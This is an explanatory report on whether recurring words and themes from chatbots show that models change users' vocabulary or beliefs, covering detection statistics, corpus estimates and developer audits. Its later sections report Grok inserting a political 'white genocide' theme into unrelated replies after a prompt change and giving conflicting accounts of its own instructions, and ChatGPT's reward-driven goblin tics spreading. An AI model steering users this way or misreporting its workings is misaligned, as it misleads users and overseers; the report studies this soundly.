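# Recurring Phrases from AI Models as Evidence of Influence on Users

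## What the evidence is meant to show

People who have never met but use the same AI chatbot sometimes start using the same unusual word or repeating the same unusual idea. If the chatbot also produces that word or idea unusually often, they may have picked it up from the chatbot. This raises a larger worry that the chatbot is changing what its users believe. Most of the evidence that researchers and journalists have collected is about words. How much it shows about beliefs is a separate and harder question.

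In *Content for Content's Sake*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes using the word "substrate" in a talk. He liked it better than "foundation" but was not sure where he had picked it up. Afterwards he saw it everywhere. He went through 90 days of his own sessions with an AI coding agent, pulled out moderately common words that appeared more often than they do in ordinary English, and looked them up in Google Trends, which tracks what people search for. Searches for every word he checked, including "substrate", had risen. He admits that the method was "not entirely scientific" and that once you notice a word, you start noticing it all the time.

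Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, tells a similar story in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*. He catches himself calling things "byte-identical" or "[something]-gated", as coding agents do. When he looked into such expressions, he found that many of them, though new to him, had existed for years in various technical fields.

If ten thousand strangers, all users of one model, did what these two men did, the model presumably wouldn't have changed their minds about substrates, since the word carries no opinion. But some chatbot users have come to share much odder things than vocabulary, including Spiralism, a set of mystical ideas about spirals and AI awareness. Whether a model changed these users' minds is a serious question.

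### Why one model sounds the same to everybody

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. A person's verbal tics reach friends and colleagues. A model's tics reach everyone who opens the app, because they are all talking to copies of one trained system. That is a lot of people: about half of US adults say they use chatbots, and 24% say they do so daily, according to the Pew Research Center's Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*

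After a model has learned from bulk text, and before releasing it, developers put it through post-training, which shapes its manner and behaviour, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. This makes the model more useful and its output more uniform. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared models from two families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, before and after post-training, by having them write stories that began "Once upon a time". The post-trained versions wrote a substantially narrower range of stories, and the range was still narrower when they were asked for several stories at once. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked this loss of variety through the stages of post-training in another family, Olmo 3, across 13 models and 15 tasks. The loss depended on the training data as well as the method, since the same method gave different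 results with different data.

The uniformity can carry over into the text people submit. Trott's *Language models and language change* reviews an experiment in which volunteers wrote argumentative essays with suggestions from GPT-3, with suggestions from InstructGPT (a model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback), or with no help. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without help, though the writers may simply have accepted the same suggestions.

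Why a model favours one word over another is less clear. Bestvater and colleagues point to kinds of writing that are over-represented in the training data, such as journalism, which uses many dashes. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the figure of speech that corrects one phrase with another, says feedback from human raters is probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that this is an inference. It relies on earlier work by Juzek and Ward on words like "delve", which found no evidence that the raw training data or the model's architecture was the cause and left open whether feedback played a role.

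For tracing influence, the cause of a model's habit matters less than how much the habit stands out. A marker is a word, phrase, symbol or theme that a model produces far more often than people did before the model existed. The comparison is with earlier writing because people writing today may already have absorbed the habit or may be pasting in the model's text. The company Graphite therefore had models summarise and rewrite 10,000 texts written before ChatGPT, then compared the results with the originals. InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026) reports that Graphite found almost 13,000 words and phrases that were about twice as common in the models' versions. Claude Opus 5.5 used "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers had.

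Markers also go out of date. Graphite estimates that Opus 5.5 cut its use of long dashes by 99%. Such changes make older lists of markers less useful for detecting AI text, but they help with tracing influence because, unlike a dash, a phrase that one model used often for a few months points to a source and a date.

### The four links

Before recurring phrases can show that a model has changed its users' beliefs, four things have to be true. The examples are invented.

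1. The phrase came from the model (source). A chat log shows the model calling a filing system a "substrate" before the user ever did.
2. The users did not get it from each other or from a common event (independence). A nurse in Lima and a plumber in Oslo, with no friends, forums or reading in common, both pick the word up from their own chats.
3. They now use it themselves (uptake). The plumber says "substrate" to a customer, with no screen in front of him. Uptake means a person's own later use of a marker, and copying or posting text that the model wrote does not count.
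4. They hold a different belief because of it (belief). The nurse used to think of chatbots as tools. After a month of conversations she thinks they are conscious, and without those conversations she would not.

Each link requires different evidence. Comparing texts can establish a phrase's source. Showing independence requires knowing who talks to whom and what they read, which cannot be learned from matching texts alone. To show uptake, a researcher needs words that the person certainly produced. To show a change in belief, a researcher needs to measure what people thought before and after talking to the model, and compare them with people who did not talk to it.

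One link can also fail while another holds. Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) quotes Allie K. Miller, an AI consultant, who reports that startup founders now catch themselves talking to people in the clipped commands they type to chatbots, a style they call "cave man speak". If so, AI has changed how they speak, but the source link fails because the style didn't come from the model. A model could also change someone's opinion without passing on a recognizable phrase, so a lack of shared wording doesn't prove that the person's beliefs are unchanged.

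### What else could explain the pattern

Five other explanations can produce the same pattern, and any study of recurring phrases has to deal with them.

The most common is that nobody has adopted anything. Someone asked a model for a text and posted it under their own name. John Gruber (2026) quotes a project by Louis Abraham that sorted the notes programmers attach to proposed code changes on the site GitHub into eight groups by vocabulary. One group made up 1.0% of the notes at the start of 2025 and 45% by the middle of 2026. Gruber reads this as Claude's repetitive word choice, and it is much easier to believe that programmers handed a dull chore to a model than that nearly half of them changed their prose style in eighteen months. The wider web has shifted as well. Bestvater and colleagues ran a detection tool over 10,000 web pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship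 in 10% of them, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. (The tool also flagged about 1% of .com pages in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, which gives a rough idea of its false alarms.)

When phrases typical of AI models appear in written text, the default assumption should be that a model may have drafted it. This applies even to careful work such as *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), which found that words AI models overuse became more common in news writing in most of those languages after ChatGPT's release, while matched words did not. The comparison with matched words makes a general drift in the language less likely, but it doesn't show whether journalists picked up the vocabulary from models or had models draft their articles. Daniel Wolkowitz, who works at an AI startup, told reporters that he struggles to tell messages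 drafted by a model from messages by people who have started to write like one, Tech Times UK reports.

Users may also copy other users. Ronacher complains that everyone in his field is now "cooked" or "locked in", and he attributes this to people signalling that they belong. A marker can spread in the same way once a few people have picked it up from a model. If a thousand people use the word, the model might have directly influenced only five of them, and the rest might have copied other people.

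The word may also have been rising before the model appeared. Researchers usually check for this by extending the earlier trend and counting only the use above it. Trott describes a study of abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, that projected each word's earlier trend in a straight line and looked for words that exceeded it after ChatGPT's release. A news event can also make many people start using a word at once. Newsweek gives the example of "Omicron", the name of a coronavirus variant. The earlier trend would not have predicted that jump, even though chatbots didn't cause it.

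Finally, the users may have asked for the theme. People interested in mysticism will ask a chatbot mystical questions and get mystical answers. Their transcripts will be similar because they share that interest, but the model will seem to be pushing one message on all of them. This is a bigger problem for themes than for words, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot to use a word like "substrate".

### Three claims that tend to merge

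Much of the confusion on this subject comes from treating three claims as one: that a model has verbal habits, that people adopt its words, and that people adopt its beliefs. The evidence for verbal habits is very strong, but it doesn't show whether users adopt the model's words or beliefs.

Press coverage often moves between these claims without distinguishing them. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) puts a finding that published writing has become less varied next to one about "delve" in everyday conversation, although the writing could have changed without any writer changing. A passage in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, moves from changes that "persisted over time" to AI's influence on moral reasoning and the logic of people's decisions. Researchers do this too, usually with more care. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human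 Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured words, and they raise the "latent cultural influence" of a few AI companies as a concern that follows from the result. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, Yakura says that word frequency can shape how people argue, and that this could change culture. He may be right, but his team only counted words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is more guarded and describes AI influence even on spoken vocabulary as a "plausible possibility".

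Levin Brinkmann, one of Yakura's co-authors, points out in the Scientific American article that people are more likely to copy those they see as knowledgeable. So someone who defers to a chatbot on wording might well adopt beliefs from it too.

Still, people can borrow a word without changing what they believe, and they even pick up words they dislike. Will Barnett, a recruiter in the Tech Times UK article, now edits messages he wrote himself so that they sound less like AI. The most interesting case in that article is Sara Wimmercranz, a Swedish investor who says she has started calling people "brilliant" and "so smart", as an over-agreeable chatbot would, in a country where the custom is to listen quietly. That looks more like a change in manners than in vocabulary. The article does not report whether she also thinks more highly of her colleagues.

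In this report, "steering" means moving users' beliefs in some direction through conversation, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition includes unintended influence because developers do not choose most of a model's habits. Graphite's head of AI told reporters that the laboratories may have less control over these quirks than people expect, and a lean towards some opinion could arise in the same unplanned way. The definition also includes moving people towards true beliefs, so a chatbot that talks people out of a false rumour is steering them. The changes must have an overall direction, however. A model that shifted its users' opinions at random would be affecting them without steering them.

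### A borrowed label

"Linguistic epidemiology" is a convenient but loose label for studying how wording spreads with the tools used to study disease: who was exposed, how common the wording was beforehand, what happened in a comparison group, and what came first. *Linguistic Epidemiology* (2003), by the linguist Nick Enfield, is about how nearly 30 languages of Southeast Asia came to share a grammatical pattern built on the verb "acquire". The Varsity (2023), a student newspaper, describes linguistic epidemiology as a field of study, based largely on Enfield's work. Researchers who study chatbot wording do not seem to have adopted the term.

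Enfield's later article, *Transmission Biases in Linguistic Epidemiology* (2008), lists four ways in which two languages can come to share a structure: both inherited it, one borrowed it, each developed it separately, or it is a coincidence. He offers no test for telling these apart ("if only I could"). He also warns against taking the comparison with disease too far, because people do not passively "catch" words. Someone who has heard a word also needs a motive to say it, which may be that the word is useful, that everybody else is saying it, or that a person they admire does.

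Enfield's account of transmission fits chatbots badly in one respect. He describes chains, in which one speaker exposes another, who then exposes a third. Epidemiologists distinguish outbreaks of that kind from those with a common source, such as a contaminated well, where the victims may never have met. The suspicion is that chatbots are a common source of phrases. To test it, someone has to show first that the phrases people use came from chatbots rather than another source, and then that people picked them up from chatbots directly rather than from each other.

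## Identifying a model from its wording

To show that a phrase came from a model, someone has to infer its source from its wording. People were making this kind of inference long before chatbots existed. Practitioners of stylometry analyze style statistically to judge who or what wrote a text. Forensic linguistics applies the study of language to legal problems, and *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) lists expert testimony about authorship among the field's tasks. If the police have three suspects for an anonymous threat, a linguist can compare the threat with emails that each suspect wrote.

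The comparison can use vocabulary, spelling, punctuation or grammar. *Back-to-basics approach can match or outperform AI in language analysis* (Stafford, 2026) describes LambdaG, a method from Andrea Nini's team at the University of Manchester that analyzes patterns of grammar and sentence construction. LambdaG matched or beat leading AI systems on most of the test datasets. Any match between texts means little if the shared feature is common in other people's writing, as when both texts contain the word "the".

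### What one word is worth

Forensic scientists often express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 100 texts by a model and 1 of every 10,000 texts by people. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.0001, or 100.

The probability that the model wrote a text containing the word isn't necessarily 99%, because it also depends on the prior, which is the probability of the model's authorship before the wording is considered. In a set of 100,000 texts, of which the model wrote 10%, the word might appear in 100 of the model's 10,000 texts and in 9 of the 90,000 human ones. The model would then have written 100 of the 109 texts that contain the word, or about 92%. If the model had written only 1% of the texts and the word were just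 as frequent in each group, the probability would be about 50%.

Some real markers have ratios of this size or larger. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, the first halves of 100,000 English news sentences from before ChatGPT and had it finish them. In a 12-word stretch of each ending, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's versions and 16 of the journalists' originals, a ratio of more than 300. "Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's versions and none of the originals. To avoid dividing by zero, the paper adds half a count to each side, which gives a ratio of about 840. If a single journalist had used the word, the ratio would have been about 280. The rarest words therefore produce the largest but least reliable ratios. The ratios also apply only to that model and to news sentences; "additionally" is not rare in student essays,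 for example.

Multiplying the ratios of several words is valid only if the words appear independently of each other, both in human texts and in model texts, and they usually don't. If two independent words each had a ratio of 100, the combined ratio would be 10,000, which would raise a prior of 10% to 99.9%. But a person who writes "intricate" probably likes ornate prose, and so is more likely than most people to write "delve". Suppose that half the texts with one of these words also contain the other, whether a person or a model wrote them. Then both words appear in 1 of 200 model texts and 1 of 20,000 human texts, so the ratio is still 100 and the second word adds no evidence.

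To avoid this mistake, researchers can measure how often words appear together. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026) measured this for 12 marker terms in more than 2.4 million open-access papers. Researchers can also count the texts that contain at least one word from a list, which doesn't require assuming that the words occur independently.

### Telling models apart

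Classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, can be surprisingly accurate at identifying which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's answers and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

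Most of the signal was in the choice of words. Accuracy was still 88.9% after punctuation and formatting were removed and the words of each answer were shuffled, but it fell to 39.1% when the letters were shuffled instead. A much simpler program that used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs reached 85.5%. The phrases that best identified a model were ordinary ones. They included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

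The models differed in what they chose to talk about as well as in their word choice. Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase the answers, and a new classifier trained on the paraphrases identified the source model 91.4% of the time. Accuracy was 91.8% for translations into Chinese and 58.1% for one-paragraph summaries. A recurring theme can therefore help identify a model even after its answers are reworded.

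The models in this experiment date from 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Later researchers treat the general finding as established. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) describes these fingerprints as stable across model families and kinds of prompt, and examines whether models that handle more than text have them too.

However, the 97% figure applies only to choosing among five models, and the classifier could not answer "none of these". When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training and then showed the classifier Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Presumably it would also have attributed human writing to one of the models. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart, with 59.8% accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

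Models can also pick up writing patterns from other models' output. The same team trained two different base models, Llama and Gemma, on one collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models apart with 96.5% accuracy before this training but only 59.8% afterwards, where chance is 50%. Developers often train models on the output of other models, so a phrase could reach users of several chatbots from one source.

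Markers that distinguish AI text from human text are often poor at distinguishing one model from another. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* ranked English words by how much each model overused them. The rankings for GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. For GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini, the correlation was 0.46. If a user has picked up a word from a chatbot, the word alone may not identify the chatbot.

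### Why single texts are hard

A person looking at one suspicious email is in a much worse position than this classifier. The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples, and it did better with longer passages, up to about 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With ten training examples, it was right 40.3% of the time on a set of four models. Most readers rely on a handful of telltale signs and can't find out how often they are wrong.

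Those signs are also easy to imitate. *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* (Rodriguez Louro, 2026) opens with a string of sentences in the style of "It's not a fad". Rodriguez Louro, a linguist, then reveals that she wrote them herself to sound like a chatbot. Someone who reads a lot of AI text might write this way without noticing.

No phrase on the usual lists proves that a model wrote a text, because people used all of them first. The words that Bestvater and colleagues count as typical of AI include "key", "significant" and "essential". Even the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction appeared about once per 10,000 words on web pages in early 2023, when AI text was still scarce, and by early 2026 it had risen to only two to three times per 10,000 words. Long dashes, the most notorious sign, appeared about 11 times per 10,000 words in early 2026, and people surely wrote plenty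 of those.

Accidentally pasted text is the closest thing to proof that a writer used a model. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang et al., 2025) mentions manuscripts that contain "regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT, or a disclaimer that begins "as an artificial intelligence (AI) language model". Either phrase is far more likely to appear in text copied from a chatbot than in text written without one, though a paper about chatbots could legitimately contain both.

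Detection software is of limited help. The Reuters Institute describes people who paste an article into an AI detector and use the percentage it returns to shame the writer on social media. Bestvater and colleagues ran two detectors, both made by Pangram, over 62,370 web pages. The detectors agreed on 96% of the pages, but much of that agreement was to be expected, because most pages are human-written and both detectors usually label them so. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61 out of a possible 1. Together, these figures imply that both detectors flagged only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

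### Counting across many texts

The two detectors agreed much more closely on the share of all pages that was AI-written. Estimating that share is easier than judging individual pages because it doesn't require identifying which ones are AI-written, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method for estimating how many people a pandemic killed. Statisticians project the number of deaths in a normal year and subtract it from the actual number. Kobak's team did the same with words in 15.1 million PubMed abstracts, projecting each word's frequency in 2024 from its frequency in 2021 and 2022.

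"Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as projected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a far more ordinary word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. That year, 454 words showed a clear excess, compared with 190 in 2021, the peak year for pandemic vocabulary. Almost all of the pandemic words were about subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", whereas nearly all of the excess words of 2024 were matters of style. The 2024 increase is therefore hard to attribute to a news event or a fashionable research topic.

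Kobak and colleagues estimated AI use by counting the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list and subtracting the number they would have expected. A list of 291 rare style words gave an excess of 13.6% of all abstracts. A separate list of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4%. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

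The estimate is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without leaving any of the listed words in it. The minimum share of abstracts edited with a model was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers in the second group may use models more, but Kobak's team also suggests that native English speakers might use them just as much and be better at spotting and deleting the odd-sounding words.

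To get from a minimum to an actual estimate, it helps to write down how the words of people and models mix. Let *a* be the share of texts that a model wrote. Then:

observed rate = (1 − *a*) × human rate + *a* × model rate

Solving for *a* gives:

*a* = (observed rate − human rate) / (model rate − human rate)

If the invented word that appears in 0.01% of human texts and 1% of model texts now appears in 0.11% of all texts, then *a* is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 10%. The excess method uses only the numerator, so for this word alone it would give a minimum of 0.1%, about a hundred times too low. That is why Kobak's team needed long lists of words.

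The human rate comes from older texts, but the model rate is harder to measure because nobody knows which models people used or what they asked for. Liang's team therefore had a model produce versions of scientific writing, measured its word frequencies, and found the mix of human and model frequencies that best fit each month's papers. When they tested the method on blends of human and model text in known proportions, its estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. For computer science abstracts from November 2022, before ChatGPT was out, the method estimated the share of model text at 2.4%, which is roughly its false alarm rate. By September 2024 the estimate was 22.5%.

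Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied the method to consumer complaints, press releases and job advertisements. In most of these, the share of LLM-assisted text rose sharply a few months after ChatGPT's release and levelled off from late 2023. They note that this could mean either that use had stopped growing or that newer models had become harder to recognise.

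A weakness of this approach is that the answer depends on the sample of model text. For computer science abstracts from early 2024, Liang's team got 18% and another team with a similar method got 35%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) attributes the difference to the choice of prompts and models, and avoids the problem by calculating a minimum for *a*. The model rate can't be higher than 100%, so putting 100% into the formula gives a minimum, which is higher than the plain excess. For example, in December 2025 "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against a projected 33%. The excess is 17 percentage points, but dividing it by the remaining 67 gives a minimum of 25%. If the word list is so long that nearly every AI-edited paper contains at least one word from it, the true model rate is close to 100% and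 the minimum is close to the real share.

By this method, 89% of full biomedical papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI writing or editing. One edited paragraph is enough for a paper to count, so the figure is not the share of text that models wrote. When Holzwarth and colleagues took random 255-word extracts, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

Bestvater and colleagues used a detector instead of word counts, and counted any web page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Their figure of 35% for pages published since ChatGPT's release is less reliable than the one for all pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable publication date and those pages are not a random sample of the web. They note that a separate study of newly published websites, based on the Internet Archive, also found 35%.

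The estimates count different things, so they are not directly comparable:

| Texts | Date | What the percentage counts | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 2024 | abstracts (a minimum) | 13.5% | Kobak and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | abstracts | 68% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | papers with any AI editing | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
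| Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | sentences | 22.5% | Liang and colleagues |
| Mathematics abstracts | September 2024 | sentences | 7.7% | Liang and colleagues |
| US consumer complaints about finance | August 2024 | sentences | 17.7% | Liang and colleagues |
| Company press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | sentences | 23.8% | Liang and colleagues |
| United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | sentences | 13.7% | Liang and colleagues |
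| Web pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | pages | 35% | Bestvater and colleagues |

### One equation, two unknowns

All of the word-count estimates assume that people's own vocabulary has stayed as it was before ChatGPT. If people have started using the model's words themselves, they now use those words more often than the estimates assume, and nobody knows how much more. The same word counts could then come from many different combinations of model-written text and change in people's own vocabulary.

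An observed rate of 0.11% for the invented word could mean that models wrote 10% of the texts and people use the word as often as before. It could also mean that models wrote none of the texts and people now use the word eleven times as often, or that models wrote 5% and the human rate has risen to about 0.063%. Counting more words doesn't help, because each new word adds both an equation and another unknown human rate.

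*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* found that use of the 20 most overused words in each language rose by an average of 15.1% in news text between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their use rose 88.9% in Romanian and fell 33.2% in Persian, though some of that may be because the mix of news sites in the data changes from year to year.

In English the rise was 25.5%. If a model uses a word 50 times as often as people do, the word becomes about 25% more common once models write half a percent of the news. The same rise would occur if models wrote none of the news and every journalist used the word about a quarter more often. The word counts are equally consistent with both explanations.

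Kobak's team say that their method cannot tell direct use of a model from people borrowing its words. Like Holzwarth and colleagues, they suspect that borrowing is much smaller and slower. Their best argument is that in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used models for help with writing, which is close to the shares that the method finds. The sudden change is also consistent with direct use, because habits of speech and writing don't usually shift across a whole profession in a year or two.

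That seems right for biomedical papers, where the numbers are so large that borrowing could hardly explain all of them. But estimates of how many papers had help from a model could still be far off. At least one word from a list of marker words appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, from which Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of papers in 2025 had such help. This assumes that about 84% of papers would have contained one of the words without help. If the true human rate had risen to 90%, the estimate would fall to about half of papers. Their test on simulated texts recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but it could not have caught such an error because the simulated human writers never changed their vocabulary.

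The human rate could also have gone down. The Reuters Institute reports that some writers now deliberately add typos or mannerisms to show that a person wrote their work. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) studies how language might change if people avoid words that sound like AI. Where people do avoid them, the estimates of AI writing are too low. A stable human rate could also hide two opposite effects, with some people picking up a model's words while others drop them.

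Counting more text of the same kind will not settle the matter. Researchers can measure the human rate separately in unscripted speech.

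## Developers' audits of recurring words

Wording can show that a phrase probably came from a particular model, but not why the model keeps producing it. The company that trained the model can investigate why, as OpenAI did for the word "goblin", because it has the training data, the scores the model's answers received in training, and the logs of what users saw.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, just after the company launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can nearly triple in use and still be rare, and OpenAI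 was not especially alarmed.

A bigger increase followed the release of GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing the word "goblin". ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Choosing it added a system prompt (instructions that a model receives before the user's first message) telling the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

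Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 27 times its proportional share. The other 97.5% of responses contained only 33.3% of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response without it.

OpenAI took this clustering as evidence against a general internet fashion for goblins, which should have shown up more evenly. But people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games, which could explain the clustering too.

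In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same task, a reward scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Since both answers were to the same task, users' interests can't explain the difference. The percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher those answers scored.

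That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblins turned up without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Part of its explanation is that habits learned under one prompt leak into others. The other part is that developers recycle model output. Some of the highly rewarded answers contained goblins, and model-written answers like these went into supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The model then produced still more goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, and further checks added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

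Outside researchers have reproduced the leak on a small scale. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins under a single system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. When it was a playful one, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher than the average under the others. This fits the pattern in ChatGPT, where most goblin mentions occurred under Nerdy but some appeared elsewhere.

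Zhao and colleagues also trained the habit twice, first with no system prompt and then under a specific one. The gap between that prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Recycled examples could have a similar effect by making goblins part of the model's default style before any personality is applied. However, the models in these experiments learned from examples that all contained the word, whereas GPT-5.4's habit began with a reward. The experiments show that such a leak is possible, but they don't establish how it happened at OpenAI.

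OpenAI retired the Nerdy option in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. This incidentally erases a marker that anyone monitoring the model's influence might have used. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never came with the Nerdy option. For Codex, the company added a written instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals", unless clearly relevant. The academic Ethan Mollick spotted the instruction a day before OpenAI published its explanation. In a post that Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces, he guessed that the model would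 otherwise "mention goblins a lot".

OpenAI's account is convincing, but the drop in mentions of goblins after March is weak evidence for it. Withdrawing the setting that produced two-thirds of those mentions would have cut their number sharply whatever the original cause. Retraining the same model without the reward would be a better test, but OpenAI reports no such run. The reward scores, mention rates during training and fine-tuning data are stronger evidence because they are separate records and all fit OpenAI's account.

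### A change to Grok's instructions

A recurring phrase can also have a cause outside training. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok also raised the subject when Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?"

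Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making almost identical points. xAI's explanation, which came nearly two days after the change, was close to her conclusion. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reproduces the opening of the statement, which says that someone altered the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that xAI did not say who was responsible. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch around the clock for bad answers.

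Mentions of goblins built up over months and several models, while Grok's replies about South Africa began within hours of the change and seemed to have stopped by the next day. A company can edit a prompt in minutes, so a theme that suddenly appears in answers to unrelated questions, then suddenly disappears, probably comes from the instructions or the surrounding software. Two months later, Grok produced replies with Nazi references, and xAI blamed an update to "an upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

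Asking the chatbot is an unreliable way to find the cause, because a language model can produce a fluent account of its own workings without having any record of them. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) quotes a reply in which Grok attributed its behaviour to an order to accept the genocide story as real. Engadget reports that Grok's reply was no when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the story.

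Reading the published prompt isn't enough either. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from that April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests xAI may have used other controls, such as additional training.

In both incidents, people noticed the same odd words in unconnected conversations, and the company then found a cause inside its own system. A developer that investigates can therefore prove the link between recurring words and their source. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's responses, and xAI described a change to a prompt, but neither company reported whether users had started using the words themselves or whether anyone's beliefs had changed.

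Influence on users would have been hard to measure in the Grok incident. In the same week, the United States admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees, and Trump said they were fleeing a genocide. A user who started talking about the subject could have got it from the news. The direction of any influence is also unclear, since many of the replies raised the subject but hedged. Nolan and Smith quote a reply about the streaming service HBO in which Grok said that courts and experts attribute the farm attacks to general crime, then added "I remain skeptical of both narratives".

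### Why ChatGPT overused "delve"

Nobody outside OpenAI could search its records to find out why ChatGPT overused "delve", so Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to identify the cause by elimination in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*.

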